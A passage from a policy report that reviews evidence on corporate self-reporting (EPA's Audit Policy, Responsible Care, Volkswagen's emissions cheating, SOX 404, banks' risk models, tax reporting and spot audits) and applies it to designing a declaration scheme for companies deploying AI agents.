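- took steps to stop it from happening again, and cooperated with EPA.

A company that meets the other conditions but found the violation some other way gets a 75% reduction in the penalty. Repeated violations don't qualify, and neither do those that caused or could cause serious harm. The company still has to hand over what it gained from the violation. The policy is only a guideline for EPA's staff, so it doesn't give companies an enforceable right to the reduction.

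The policy was still in force in 2025. EPA added better terms for new owners of a site in 2008, and in December 2015 it moved most disclosures to an online system called eDisclosure. The system automatically closes many cases about failures to report hazardous chemicals if the company certifies that it met every condition. For most other violations, the system only acknowledges the disclosure, and EPA decides whether the company qualifies if the agency later considers enforcement. As a result, a company can get a quick and certain answer about a paperwork violation but may wait indefinitely for one about illegal emissions.

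### What companies confess to

By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities, and EPA cited these totals as proof that its Audit Policy worked. To see what the violations were, Pfaff and Sanchirico compared 137 Audit Policy cases from 1994 to 1999, containing about 3,400 violations, with more than 18,000 cases that EPA brought in the ordinary way over the same years.

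Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the violations that companies disclosed, but 17.0% of those that EPA found itself. In one case, the telephone company GTE failed to tell authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid at 229 sites, which EPA counted as 511 violations.

A reporting failure isn't always trivial, since a fire crew needs to know what is stored in a burning building. Pfaff and Sanchirico therefore also compared fines, using the amount EPA proposed before any discount. The average fine per violation was $5,674 in the Audit Policy cases, $17,800 in EPA's ordinary administrative cases, and $527,236 in the cases EPA took to court. Self-reported violations also drew lower average fines within most of the individual laws, so the difference isn't only due to companies self-reporting under different laws.

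The discount itself may explain much of this. If a company keeps quiet, it has a probability p of being caught and paying the full fine F. If it confesses, it pays only the part of F that represents its gains. Writing x for the punitive share of the fine, confession is cheaper when

pF > (1 − x)F, or x > 1 − p

Whether confessing saves a company money depends on what share of the fine is punitive, not on the fine's size. GTE had saved $52,264 by not reporting its batteries, while the punitive part came to $2.38 million, or 98% of the total. At that share, confessing is cheaper on average if the chance of being caught is above about 2%. If a factory's savings from not installing a filter make up half the fine, confessing makes financial sense only if the factory thinks it is more likely than not to be caught.

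On the figures used earlier for the refund agent, a wholesaler that stayed silent risked a $3.8 million fine plus the return of its $200,000 saving. The fine is 95% of that total (the punitive share), so under EPA's terms the wholesaler would be indifferent between disclosing and staying silent at a 5% chance of detection. With a $400,000 fine, which is more realistic for a company of its size, the punitive share falls to 67%, and the wholesaler would stay silent unless it saw at least a one-in-three chance of being caught. A discount modeled on EPA's would mostly attract deployers that forgot to file something and saved very little by it.

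Pfaff and Sanchirico offer other explanations. Missing paperwork may be cheaper to find than leaks. Some small confessions may be attempts at distraction, as mentioned earlier. Companies may also fear that private plaintiffs will use a disclosure about emissions against them in court. Some companies probably find serious violations, fix them and tell nobody, which is good for the environment but earns no discount and never appears in EPA's data. It isn't possible to tell from the records which of these explanations matters most.

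*Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment*, a later study, supports the main finding. It compared all 551 companies that used the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 that had been caught instead. Companies that confessed tended to be larger, and to confess to violations of reporting rules. The study found no evidence that inspections made companies more likely to use the policy. Michael Toffel and Jodi Short, in their own work on the policy, cite other research that found facilities were more likely to confess after greater scrutiny. The evidence on whether inspections lead to confessions is mixed, although the theory of self-reporting predicts that they do.

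### Whether those who confess improve

Disclosing even a minor violation could be useful if it identified companies that police themselves well. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) treats disclosure as a signal in the economist's sense, meaning that it is informative because it costs an insincere company more than a sincere one. Many voluntary programmes don't meet this condition. EPA promoted WasteWise, a waste-reduction programme, by telling companies that the time and money they put in "is up to you!", so joining revealed almost nothing about them. The Audit Policy, by contrast, requires a company to run an auditing system and admit to the regulator that it has broken the law.

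Toffel and Short matched 688 facilities that had disclosed violations with others that had not, for a total sample of 19,986, all subject to the Clean Air Act. The matched facilities were in the same industry and had the same numbers of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two years before the disclosure. The main outcome was the number of "one-time releases", meaning toxic releases caused by accidents and other abnormal events such as a ruptured tank. Regular audits ought to prevent some of these.

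| Facilities that disclosed, compared with matched ones that did not | One-time releases | Inspections |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20% fewer | 17% fewer |
| No violations or enforcement actions in the year of disclosure or the two before | 23% fewer | 23% fewer |
| At least one in those years | No clear change | No clear change |

The facilities had averaged 1.7 such releases a year, so a 20% drop is about one fewer every three years. Facilities with a poor record also had 7% fewer, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The gap between the two groups is also uncertain (p = 0.06). The results better support the conclusion that self-reporting was a good sign at facilities with a clean record than the conclusion that it meant nothing at the others.

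The published version, Toffel and Short (2011), also found better regulatory compliance among facilities that disclosed violations, and concluded that they deserved the lighter scrutiny they received. EPA had never promised them fewer inspections, and its staff disagreed about how to interpret a disclosure. One inspector told the researchers that she would be less suspicious of a facility that came forward, while another said he would be more suspicious, because a facility that makes one mistake is probably making others.

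The policy may not have caused the improvement, because facilities chose whether to disclose and matching on past records can't capture everything behind that choice. A new manager who takes safety seriously might start audits, disclose an old violation and repair the tanks in the same year, with or without a discount. In that case, disclosure would still be useful as a signal.

The count of one-time releases is also self-reported, since it comes from the TRI, but its bias probably runs in the opposite direction. A facility that starts auditing itself should notice and report more of its accidents, which would make its record look worse.

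### A promise without an inspector

The whole chemical industry's reputation suffered after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the industry's US trade association created Responsible Care, a programme with more than 100 recommended management practices, and made it a condition of membership.

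*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes how each member company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association the result, signed by its chief executive. Nobody outside the company had to verify it. Under the codes, companies had to work on reducing waste, but not by any specified amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements.

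Some scholars expected this to work anyway, since chief executives might be embarrassed in front of their peers and weaker companies might learn from stronger ones. Others predicted that companies would join for the reputation and do little. King and Lenox tested both predictions using data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 chemical facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. Of these firms, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry.

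Members were dirtier than non-members at the start, but that alone doesn't count against the programme, because the companies with the worst reputations had the most to gain from joining. How fast emissions fell afterwards is a better test, and King and Lenox found no evidence that members improved faster. King later made the stronger claim, in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business), that members had reduced their toxic emissions more slowly than companies outside the programme. These figures also come from the TRI, so members that became more careful about reporting would seem to improve more slowly than they did.

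The association then changed the programme's leadership, brought in third-party verification and set up a way to discipline companies that didn't comply. King says the research played a direct role in these changes. The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, still requires outside audits. King thought the early signs were good because members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste.

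Emissions data from a longer period are less encouraging. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, comparing members with other US chemical plants before and after certification became mandatory in 2005. On average, certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions, possibly because an auditor can approve a company for following a management code without checking how much it emits. An agent scheme could have the same problem if assessors confirmed only that the wholesaler has an approval policy and a named supervisor.

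### Volkswagen and the known test

Carmakers test new models themselves, or pay a laboratory to do it, and submit the results for approval. The car runs on rollers while a driver follows a published schedule of speeds. A fixed schedule makes results comparable between models, but it also means the manufacturer knows in advance exactly what the car will have to do.

Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised the driving schedule used in emissions tests. According to the notice of violation that EPA issued in September 2015, the software detected a test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. Steering helped to reveal a test because the car is tested on rollers, where the wheels turn but nobody steers. When the readings matched a test, the car ran its pollution controls fully. On the road it ran them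 less and emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

Outsiders discovered the gap by testing the cars on ordinary roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, had commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars with portable instruments. In 2014 they reported that one Volkswagen exceeded the US limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by 5 to 20, although both had passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit, which showed that a diesel could meet the standard on the road. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for an update. It admitted the deception only after California's regulator had retested the cars and the authorities had refused to approve the next year's models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

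A manufacturer can also do well on a known test without breaking the law. Europe's old fuel-consumption test let carmakers prepare the car with favourable tyres and a fully charged battery. Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, compared official ratings with actual fuel use, as recorded by Dutch drivers' fuel cards. The gap widened as European governments tied taxes and emission limits to the ratings. Using several such datasets, the International Council on Clean Transportation estimated that real consumption exceeded the official figure by about 9% for cars sold in 2001 and 42% for those sold in 2015.

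Reynaert and Sallee also examined who loses when carmakers game the test. Buyers were misled about running costs, but gaming the test is cheaper than building a more efficient engine, and competition led carmakers to pass on part of the saving in lower prices. In most of their simulations buyers gained overall, even those who believed the ratings. The losses fell on everyone affected by the extra emissions. This matters for agents because a regulator can't count on customers to complain about a misleading declaration if they share in the savings. For example, a restaurant may not object to a wholesaler's unsupervised agent if it gets cheaper mixers as a result.

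A company that knows about a test in advance has reason to prepare for it, and more reason when more depends on the result. For example, air pollution in the United States is worse on days when government monitors are scheduled to be off. If the wholesaler knows that an assessor will plant bad refunds in the queue during the first week of March, it can put its most careful employee on duty that week. The result would be accurate for that week but might not hold for the rest of the year.

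Changing the test helps. The EU began replacing its laboratory procedure with a more realistic one in 2017, and it now collects fuel data from meters inside new cars. The first results, for cars registered in 2021, showed an average gap of about 20% for petrol and diesel cars. Plug-in hybrids emitted about three and a half times their official figure, mainly because drivers charged them less often than the test assumed. This can happen without cheating, and the regulator discovered its wrong assumption only when it measured how people used the cars.

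### What separated the better results from the worse

Among programmes that asked companies to police themselves, facilities with clean records that used the Audit Policy had the best results, and Responsible Care in its early years had the worst. Both groups had promised to manage themselves, but the Audit Policy facilities had reported a specific violation to a regulator that could inspect them the following week, while the chemical companies in Responsible Care had sent a progress report to their own trade association.

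Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when such promises hold at US facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators heavily inspected them and their competitors, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with a poor compliance record were less likely to follow through. A company that promises to reform while a case against it is pending may mainly want to end the case.

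If frequent inspections help make companies keep their promises, then rewarding companies that confess with 23% fewer inspections could gradually make them less likely to keep those promises. Toffel and Short's data cover at most five years after a disclosure, which may be too short to show this effect. Regulators could avoid the problem by rewarding confession with lower fines instead of fewer inspections.

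The worst discrepancies were Volkswagen's emissions, the methane leaks and the fuel-consumption gap. All three came to light when someone measured the outcome in normal use, without relying on the company's figures or its choice of test. More careful audits of the paperwork would have missed most of them, because the laboratory results were real and the companies had used the approved methane formulas.

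A past record is the hardest of these conditions for an agent scheme to reproduce. Toffel and Short could sort facilities using years of Clean Air Act inspection records, but most deployers have never had an agent inspected. Until they have, the scheme's operators can't tell which self-reported violations come from deployers with a good compliance history, and they have no good basis for inspecting anyone less.

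## Self-assessment in finance and tax

Regulators in finance and tax have long records of compliance, and three of their regimes base what a party owes or must do on that party's own figures. Managers of American public companies assess their own accounting controls, large banks estimate the risk of their own loans, and taxpayers declare their own income. Researchers have compared these figures with facts that emerged later or that others had recorded.

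### Managers who assess their own controls

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404(a) requires the managers of every public company to assess each year whether the company's internal controls over financial reporting work. One such control might stop the employee who approves a payment from also recording it. If managers know of a serious flaw, called a material weakness, they can't describe the controls as effective.

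Section 404(b) also requires the company's auditor to test the controls and give a separate opinion. According to GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares don't need this opinion. Companies with up to $700 million of such shares are also exempt if their revenue is below $100 million. Many newly listed companies are exempt for up to five years.

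A manager's statement that accounting controls work resembles the wholesaler's statement that an employee reviews large refunds. Both describe a process inside the company that outsiders rarely see, so false statements are hard to count. Rice and Weber (2012) addressed this problem in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* by studying companies that later restated their accounts, or corrected published figures, because of errors that stemmed from weak controls. All of these companies should have reported a weakness at the time, but only 32.4% did. The others and their auditors said the controls were effective.

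Companies were less likely to report a weakness if they needed outside capital or paid their auditor more for non-audit services. Rice and Weber found that reporting was more likely where the auditor had put in more effort, or where management or the auditor had recently changed. New managers may find a weakness easier to admit because they can blame it on their predecessors.

The sample leaves out companies that found a weakness, reported it and fixed it before it caused an error. Companies may therefore report more than 32.4% of all weaknesses. But investors most need a warning from companies whose accounts are wrong, and about two-thirds of those companies gave none.

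The American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404* describes a later study by Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu that suggests a reason. Of 659 companies that restated their accounts between November 2004 and 2010, 134 had reported a weakness in advance. Another 314 reported one only when they restated. The companies that had reported in advance generally fared worse afterwards. They were about 6% more likely to face action by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, and 5% to 10% more likely to face a class-action lawsuit. Their top managers were 15% to 26% more likely to leave.

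The researchers accounted for the size and length of the misstatement, although companies that gave a warning may still have had worse problems that the data don't show. Their explanation is that a warning proves management knew about the weakness, whereas managers who said nothing can claim they didn't. Coors had the same problem with its brewery audit, but it had volunteered its findings, while these companies were legally required to disclose theirs. An agent scheme would repeat the mistake if, after a loss, it treated a wholesaler that had declared "our reviewer misses a third of bad refunds" more harshly than one that had declared "human review is effective".

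### What an auditor's opinion adds

*Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimated what small companies gain and lose by not needing the auditor's opinion. The exemption saved them a total of $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014. The sample contained 5,302 exempt firms, according to Free Writings' *Section 404b auditor attestation real costs* (2018), so the saving was about $73,000 per firm.

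About 9.3% of the exempt firms that reported effective controls had ineffective ones, and the study estimates that an auditor's opinion lowers this figure to 5.8%. At $73,000 each, opinions on 1,000 such firms would cost $73 million and prevent about 35 false reports, or roughly $2 million per report prevented. About 58 false reports would remain.

Ge and colleagues estimate that the false reports cost more than the firms saved in fees. Firms that didn't admit their weaknesses also tended not to fix them, which lowered their operating performance by $719 million in total. Their share prices also took longer to fall, which delayed a $935 million decline in market value. The two amounts shouldn't simply be added together, because investors who sold at an inflated price gained what the buyers lost. The $719 million alone is nearly twice the saving in fees, though it is less certain than the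 saving because it is based on firms that were only suspected of misreporting.

The exemption helps every exempt firm a little and harms shareholders of the minority that misreport. A lighter tier for AI agents would probably distribute benefits and harms similarly, so most deployers in it would have good reason to defend it.

In a sample of 98 companies, GAO found that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year a company lost its exemption. They had already risen by $80,000 the year before, partly because some companies pay their auditor to examine the controls early. One exempt biotechnology company expected its audit fees to rise from $500,000 to $1 million.

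There is also evidence that self-assessment helps without an auditor. *Is SOX 404(A) management internal control reporting an effective alternative* studied companies with market values below $150 million. After managers at companies exempt from the audit requirement had to start assessing their controls, material misstatements became less likely, and the improvement was greater than at small companies that needed an auditor's opinion. The audited companies had come under the rules earlier and may already have fixed the easiest problems. Still, the result suggests that requiring managers to look for problems is useful even if no auditor checks their assessment.

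Restatement rates are also similar. SEC figures for 2014 to 2016, which GAO reproduces, show that 2.5% of exempt companies issued a material restatement each year, compared with 2.7% of the smaller companies that needed an auditor's opinion. The rate was 4.0% for newly listed companies, which were also exempt. But these rates include only errors that someone found, and an auditor who tests controls may find more of them.

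Auditors also miss many problems with companies' controls. GAO cites a 2023 study of companies that later restated their accounts, which found that auditors had criticised the controls in advance at only 34% of them. At the other 66%, auditors had approved the controls and changed their opinion after the problem became public. Third-party assessors of agents could easily do no better, since they would also be paid by the client and judge a process from samples and documents.

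The United States may soon rely more heavily on managers' own assessments. In May 2026 the SEC proposed requiring the auditor's opinion only from the largest established companies (*Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status*, 2026). The main threshold would rise from $700 million to $2 billion of publicly held shares (Gibson Dunn, *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations*). Managers would still have to assess their own controls (Cooley, *SEC proposes simplified filer status rules and expanded disclosure accommodations*, 2026).

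Georgiev (2026), a law professor who opposes the proposal in its current form, says about 1,600 companies would no longer need an auditor's opinion, a 58% reduction in the number that do. The requirement would also apply only to companies with at least five years of their own reporting history. GE Vernova, which has $144 billion of publicly held shares, could become exempt because it separated from General Electric too recently. *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (Umesh, 2026) reports that accounting firms are lobbying against the change and have more than $400 million in fees at stake.

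### Banks that estimate their own risk

A bank must fund part of its lending with capital, which is mostly shareholders' money and can absorb losses. Capital usually costs a bank more than deposits do, so banks prefer to hold less of it. Regulators in most large economies follow standards from the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors. The first standards gave each broad type of loan a fixed risk weight. Since Basel II, the second version, many large banks have been able to use their own models instead. In simplified form:

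capital = loan × risk weight × 8%

The risk weight depends on the bank's estimate of how likely the borrower is to default within a year. The figures below come from the Basel II formula for a two-and-a-half-year company loan, if the bank expects to lose 45% of it in a default.

| Bank's estimate of default within a year | Risk weight | Capital for a $100 million loan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 69.6% | $5.6 million |
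| 1% | 92.3% | $7.4 million |
| 2% | 114.9% | $9.2 million |

If the true chance of default is 2% and the bank reports 1%, it needs $1.8 million less capital and can use the difference to lend more. As with gradual scoring of agents, the requirement rises smoothly with the reported chance of default, so a bank can gain a little by slightly understating that chance for almost any loan.

Banks' estimates of default risk are easier to test than agent scores, because borrowers either default or don't. A single default proves little, but among thousands of loans that a bank gives a 1% chance of defaulting within a year, about 1% should default each year if the estimate is accurate. Behn, Haselmann and Vig made this comparison in *The limits of model-based regulation*, using German banks after Germany introduced the model-based approach. The banks' regulatory estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage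 points below actual default rates.

Behn and colleagues found that the banks charged higher interest on loans made under the model-based approach, which suggests they knew these loans were riskier and weren't simply making an honest mistake with models fitted to good years. Large banks had lower capital charges as a result and expanded their lending by taking business from smaller banks that didn't use models. In a later version of the paper, Behn and colleagues also found that banks under-reported risk more where they had more to gain from it.

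The interest rates are useful evidence because a bank that sets them too low loses its own money. An inspector could look for similar evidence about an agent. If the wholesaler declares that wrong refunds will be rare and small, but its finance department has set aside $300,000 to cover them, that reserve is probably a better guide to what the company believes.

Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, compared banks' risk estimates for syndicated loans, in which several banks lend to the same borrower and each makes its own estimate of the risk. Banks with less capital reported lower risk than other banks in the same syndicate. Safer borrowers can't explain the difference, because the borrower was the same. The pattern was stronger for large, risky and opaque loans, where a bank gains more from a low estimate or an outsider would find it harder to dispute.

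Low-capital banks' estimates also explained loan prices less well. Plosser and Santos conclude that these estimates were too low and less informative. A supervisor therefore couldn't correct them just by adding a fixed amount to each.

An agent scheme could run a similar test when many companies use the same vendor's product with nearly the same settings. If the companies that a high tier would cost the most consistently report lower scores, the authority has evidence of bias before it inspects anyone. It would still need inspections to identify the false answers, since two refund agents from one vendor may have different limits and supervisors.

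Banks also report their trading risk, which is checked against actual results every day. A bank typically states a loss that it expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. If the estimate is accurate, the bank should exceed it two or three times in a year of 250 trading days. Under the Basel rules, supervisors count how often each bank's losses exceed its estimate and require more capital from banks where this happens too often.

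*The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) found that when a bank's equity capital fell, its losses exceeded the level it had stated substantially more often in the following quarter. Turbulent markets could produce this pattern without dishonesty, because they reduce a bank's capital and make its losses harder to predict. Begley and colleagues therefore examined banks' behaviour around a point in the Basel rules where the expected benefit of under-reporting changes abruptly. The results supported the view that banks under-reported partly to save capital.

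Under-reporting was especially common when the whole financial system was under stress, so supervisors' information was least reliable when they most needed it. Automatic checks against results didn't prevent this. A likely reason is that the penalty comes only after violations have accumulated, while a bank that is short of capital benefits immediately from reporting a low figure.

### A limit on what a low estimate can save

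Under the Basel Committee's remedy, the output floor, a bank can still use its models, but its total requirement can't fall below 72.5% of what the standardised approach would give, as *Basel III output floor set to bind 24% of banks* explains. The standardised approach uses risk weights that regulators set. Regulators don't have to prove any estimate wrong for the floor to apply. *Do Not Blame Basel* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, says the floor responds to repeated findings that banks' risk figures varied for reasons other than real differences between their portfolios.

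For example, the standardised approach normally gives loans to large unrated companies a weight of 100%, so a $100 million loan needs $8 million of capital. The floor is 72.5% of that, or $5.8 million. If all of a bank's loans were like this one, it would gain nothing by lowering its estimate below about 0.5%.

The floor also affects honest banks. If a borrower's true chance of default is 0.1%, the model would require only $2.4 million, but a bank full of such loans would still have to hold $5.8 million for each, so it would have less reason to prefer very safe borrowers. The floor doesn't stop a bank from reporting 1% instead of 2%, because the capital required is above the floor in both cases.

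The floor was in effect in around 80% of the 27 member jurisdictions by October 2025, according to the Basel Committee (2025). Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel 3* (2026) reports that the EU is phasing it in, but CEPS says banks have used a 2026 European Commission consultation to call for a weaker version. KPMG's *Basel 3.1* gives a UK start date of January 2027, with the full floor applying from January 2030.

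According to Forvis Mazars' *Basel III*, US regulators proposed a different solution in March 2026, which would remove most model-based approaches to credit risk, and took comments until 18 June. CEPS argues that European banks can't cite this as a precedent for a weaker floor, because a bank that can't use its own model doesn't need a floor on that model's estimates.

A floor would also reduce the incentive to misdescribe an agent. Suppose any agent that can reach a payment system had to carry at least 72.5% of the $200,000 in extra controls that the high tier requires. The wholesaler could then save at most $55,000 with a false answer. Under the deterrence condition given earlier, the fine needed at a 5% chance of detection would fall from $3.8 million to a little over $1 million.

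Controls are harder to divide than capital, so in practice the floor might be a short list of controls, such as logging and one outside test, for every agent in the category. The floor would fail if the deployer could falsely deny that the agent has access to a payment system, so that information would need to come from someone else.

### Why people report their wages accurately

Tax authorities learn many facts about taxpayers from third parties. Employers report what they paid each worker, and banks report the interest they paid each saver. Nobody sends a similar report when a householder pays a plumber in cash.

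Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, measured the difference this makes in Denmark, using a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. The tax authorities thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The following year, they sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

The working-paper version of *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* gives an evasion rate of 0.3% for income that third parties also reported, and 37% for income that only the taxpayer reported. Third parties reported about 95% of all income. These figures imply that Danes evaded tax on about 2% of their income, and that nearly nine-tenths of the evasion involved self-reported income. The true rate for self-reported income may be higher than 37%, because even a thorough audit can miss cash.

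People who want to cheat might choose work that pays in cash, so some of the gap could reflect who earns each kind of income. The letters avoid this problem because the authorities picked the recipients at random, so recipients should have been as honest on average as everyone else. Kleven and colleagues found that the letters had a significant effect on self-reported income, and that the effect was larger when the letter gave a higher probability of an audit.

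US figures show a similar pattern. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) groups income by how much third parties report about it. The IRS's *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024) gives a net misreporting rate for each group. This rate is roughly the share of the true amount that taxpayers leave out, after subtracting what they overreport.

| What others report to the IRS | Examples | Net misreporting rate |
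|---|---|---|
| Nearly everything, and the payer also withholds tax | Wages and salaries | 1% |
| Nearly everything | Interest, dividends, pensions | 6% |
| Some of it | Capital gains, partnership income | 15% |
| Little or nothing | Sole traders' profits, farm income, rent | 55% |

Income in the last group accounts for $179 billion (47%) of the $381 billion that individuals were projected to underpay by understating their 2022 tax, according to CRFB's *IRS Estimates a $606 Billion Tax Gap for 2022*. Tax Policy Center's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* reports that the IRS has delayed its newer estimates, so these rates are still the latest. The IRS based them on audits of returns for 2014 to 2016 and projected the results forward.

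Honesty alone does not easily explain the gradient, since many people have income in more than one row and report it all on the same signed return. NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* (2010) attributes low evasion in rich countries more to third-party reporting than to moral reluctance to cheat. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez also mention an earlier randomised experiment in which appeals to social norms and fairness had no effect on compliance.

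Penalties don't explain the difference in compliance either, because the law doesn't generally punish hiding a dollar of wages more than hiding a dollar of rent. The chance of detection does differ. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez point out that the audit rate is a poor measure of this chance when employers and banks report income directly. A computer compares every return with these reports and finds any discrepancy, even if the tax authority audits almost nobody.

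This greatly reduces the fine needed to ensure honesty. If the chance of detection were 99%, a fine of about $2,000 would deter the wholesaler. Almost any company could pay that, so the scheme would no longer depend on fines that would bankrupt the deployer.

A third-party record also differs from a third-party assessment. The auditors who approved weak controls had to judge how well a process worked, which even a careful person could get wrong. A payroll report contains a number that the employer already needed for its own accounts. The employer usually has little reason to understate it, because wages reduce its taxable profit. Third-party reporting fails when the employer and worker agree on cash in hand, since both may save money and neither reports the payment.

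### Which answers about an agent resemble wages

An answer on an agent declaration is like wages on a tax return if someone else records the same fact for their own purposes and has no strong reason to falsify it. Here is how some of the refund agent's answers compare.

| What the wholesaler declares | Who else has a record | Resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Which language model the agent uses, and how much | The model's provider, which bills for it | Wages |
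| The total it refunds to customers | The bank and the restaurants | Wages, but only for the total |
| Whether the agent can post to the ledger | A cloud or software company, if it hosts the agent | Wages if the host reports it, otherwise cash |
| Whether someone approved each large refund | Often only the wholesaler's own system | A shop's own sales ledger |
| Whether the employee reads what they approve | Nobody | Cash |
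| How much damage a fault could do | Nobody, since this is a forecast | Cash |

Whether the agent can post to the ledger is the most useful answer to move into the first group. ARC uses the highest score, so one verified 3 keeps the agent in the high tier, whatever the wholesaler enters for the other eleven dimensions. A scheme that averaged the scores would need many more verified answers to give the same protection.

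When the tier depends on several answers, deployers may switch to understating risk in the answers nobody can check, much as a sole trader whose card sales are visible can still exaggerate expenses. An authority that obtained good records of agents' permissions might then see more deployers report "fully reversible" actions and "close human supervision". A sudden change in those answers would be a reason for an inspection.

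Outside records don't help much unless they reach the authority and identify the agent. The wholesaler's bank can confirm that $40,000 went out in refunds last month, but not whether software or an employee approved them. The model's provider can see that the agent is active but may not know that one of its tools posts to the ledger. Someone would have to combine the bank's and provider's records, and neither company currently has a general duty to report on a customer's agents. How much tool and cloud logs can help depends on who controls them.

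The record-holder's interests can also affect how reliable the records are. A software company that hosts the agent wants to keep the wholesaler as a customer, and might offer a setting that makes its reports look better. A restaurant that receives too small a refund will probably complain, but one that receives too much may keep quiet. Customers' records would therefore reveal underpaid refunds much more reliably than overpaid ones.

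Some answers, like cash income, have no outside record, but the questions behind them can sometimes be replaced with ones that do. Nobody can report whether an employee pays attention, but an outside firm could test this with planted refunds on dates it chooses and send the result straight to the authority. The wholesaler would then not have to describe how well its supervision works. Forecasts of damage are harder to replace, but if the bank capped the agent's daily payments, the direct loss would at least be limited to an amount the bank knows.

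## Spot audits: how many, of whom and by whom

An authority can learn roughly how many declarations are false by checking only a few of them. If a share f of declarations is false and the authority audits n at random, the chance that it examines at least one false declaration is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

When 10% of attestations are false, 29 spot audits have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. The total number of deployers hardly affects this result, but it greatly affects each deployer's chance of being audited. The last column assumes 10,000 deployers.

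| Share of declarations that are false | Audits needed for a 95% chance of finding one | Each deployer's chance of an audit |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 0.14% |
| 10% | 29 | 0.29% |
| 5% | 59 | 0.59% |
| 1% | 299 | 2.99% |

A small sample of audits can measure dishonesty without deterring it. If a deployer has a 0.29% chance of being audited, the fine would have to be nearly $69 million to outweigh a $200,000 saving under the deterrence condition given earlier.

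Twenty-nine audits also give only a rough estimate of how many declarations are false. If three of the 29 turn out to be false, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%. Thirty false declarations in 300 audits would narrow the range to between about 7% and 14%, which is good enough to tell whether the scheme has a serious problem. Auditors will also miss some false declarations. If 10% of declarations are false and auditors miss 30% of the false ones they examine, the chance that 29 audits expose at least one falls to 88%, and the authority needs 42 audits to get back to 95%. It will also measure a false rate of 7%, on average, instead of 10%.

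Deterrence costs far more than measurement. At $20,000 per audit, the figure used earlier, the 29 audits for measurement cost $580,000. Deterring deployers by giving each one a 20% chance of an audit would take 2,000 audits and cost $40 million a year. An authority that can't afford this has to decide which deployers to audit more often.

### Checking past offenders more often

In 1988, the economist Winston Harrington showed how a regulator can get more compliance from limited inspections and fines by sorting firms into two groups. It inspects most firms rarely. When it catches a firm breaking the rules, it moves that firm into a second group, which it inspects more often, and moves it back once an inspection finds it compliant.

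Suppose the fine for a false declaration is $400,000. Each year, the authority has a 3% chance of auditing an ordinary deployer and a 20% chance of auditing a listed offender. On its own, the 20% chance wouldn't keep the wholesaler honest. Lying would still gain it $80,000 a year on average, because it would have an 80% chance of keeping $200,000 and a 20% chance of paying $400,000. But lying in the ordinary group gains it $182,000 a year, so it wants to get off the list. If it values money a year away at 90% of money today, getting off the list is worth about $590,000. A one-in-five chance of getting off next year is worth about $107,000 now, which is more than the $80,000 it could gain by lying again, so the wholesaler tells the truth while it is on the list.

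A listed deployer wants to return to the group that is audited less often, where it can lie more safely, so the list doesn't deter first offences. With a 3% chance of an audit each year, an unlisted deployer could lie for 33 years on average before its first audit. The list would deter first offences better if being on it were expensive, for example because listed deployers had to pay for their extra audits.

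EPA treats repeat offenders in a similar way, with high fines and the label "high priority violator". Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, modelled how plants decide when to invest in pollution controls under this system. They estimated that without escalation, pollution damage would be 164% higher if fines stayed the same, and fines would have to rise by 519% to hold damage constant.

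These figures come from simulations and depend on inspectors finding violations. Blundell and colleagues illustrate the idea with a simple case in which inspectors visit every plant in every period and never miss a violation. An authority that audits 3% of deployers is in a much weaker position, because most offenders never get a record it could act on.

Escalating penalties suit declarations that may contain honest mistakes. The authority could respond to a first wrong answer by having it corrected and putting the agent on the list, and impose the heavy fine only for a second. It would have to attach the record to the company and its owners, because a deployer could otherwise retire the listed agent and register the same software under a new name.

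### Audits on a published schedule

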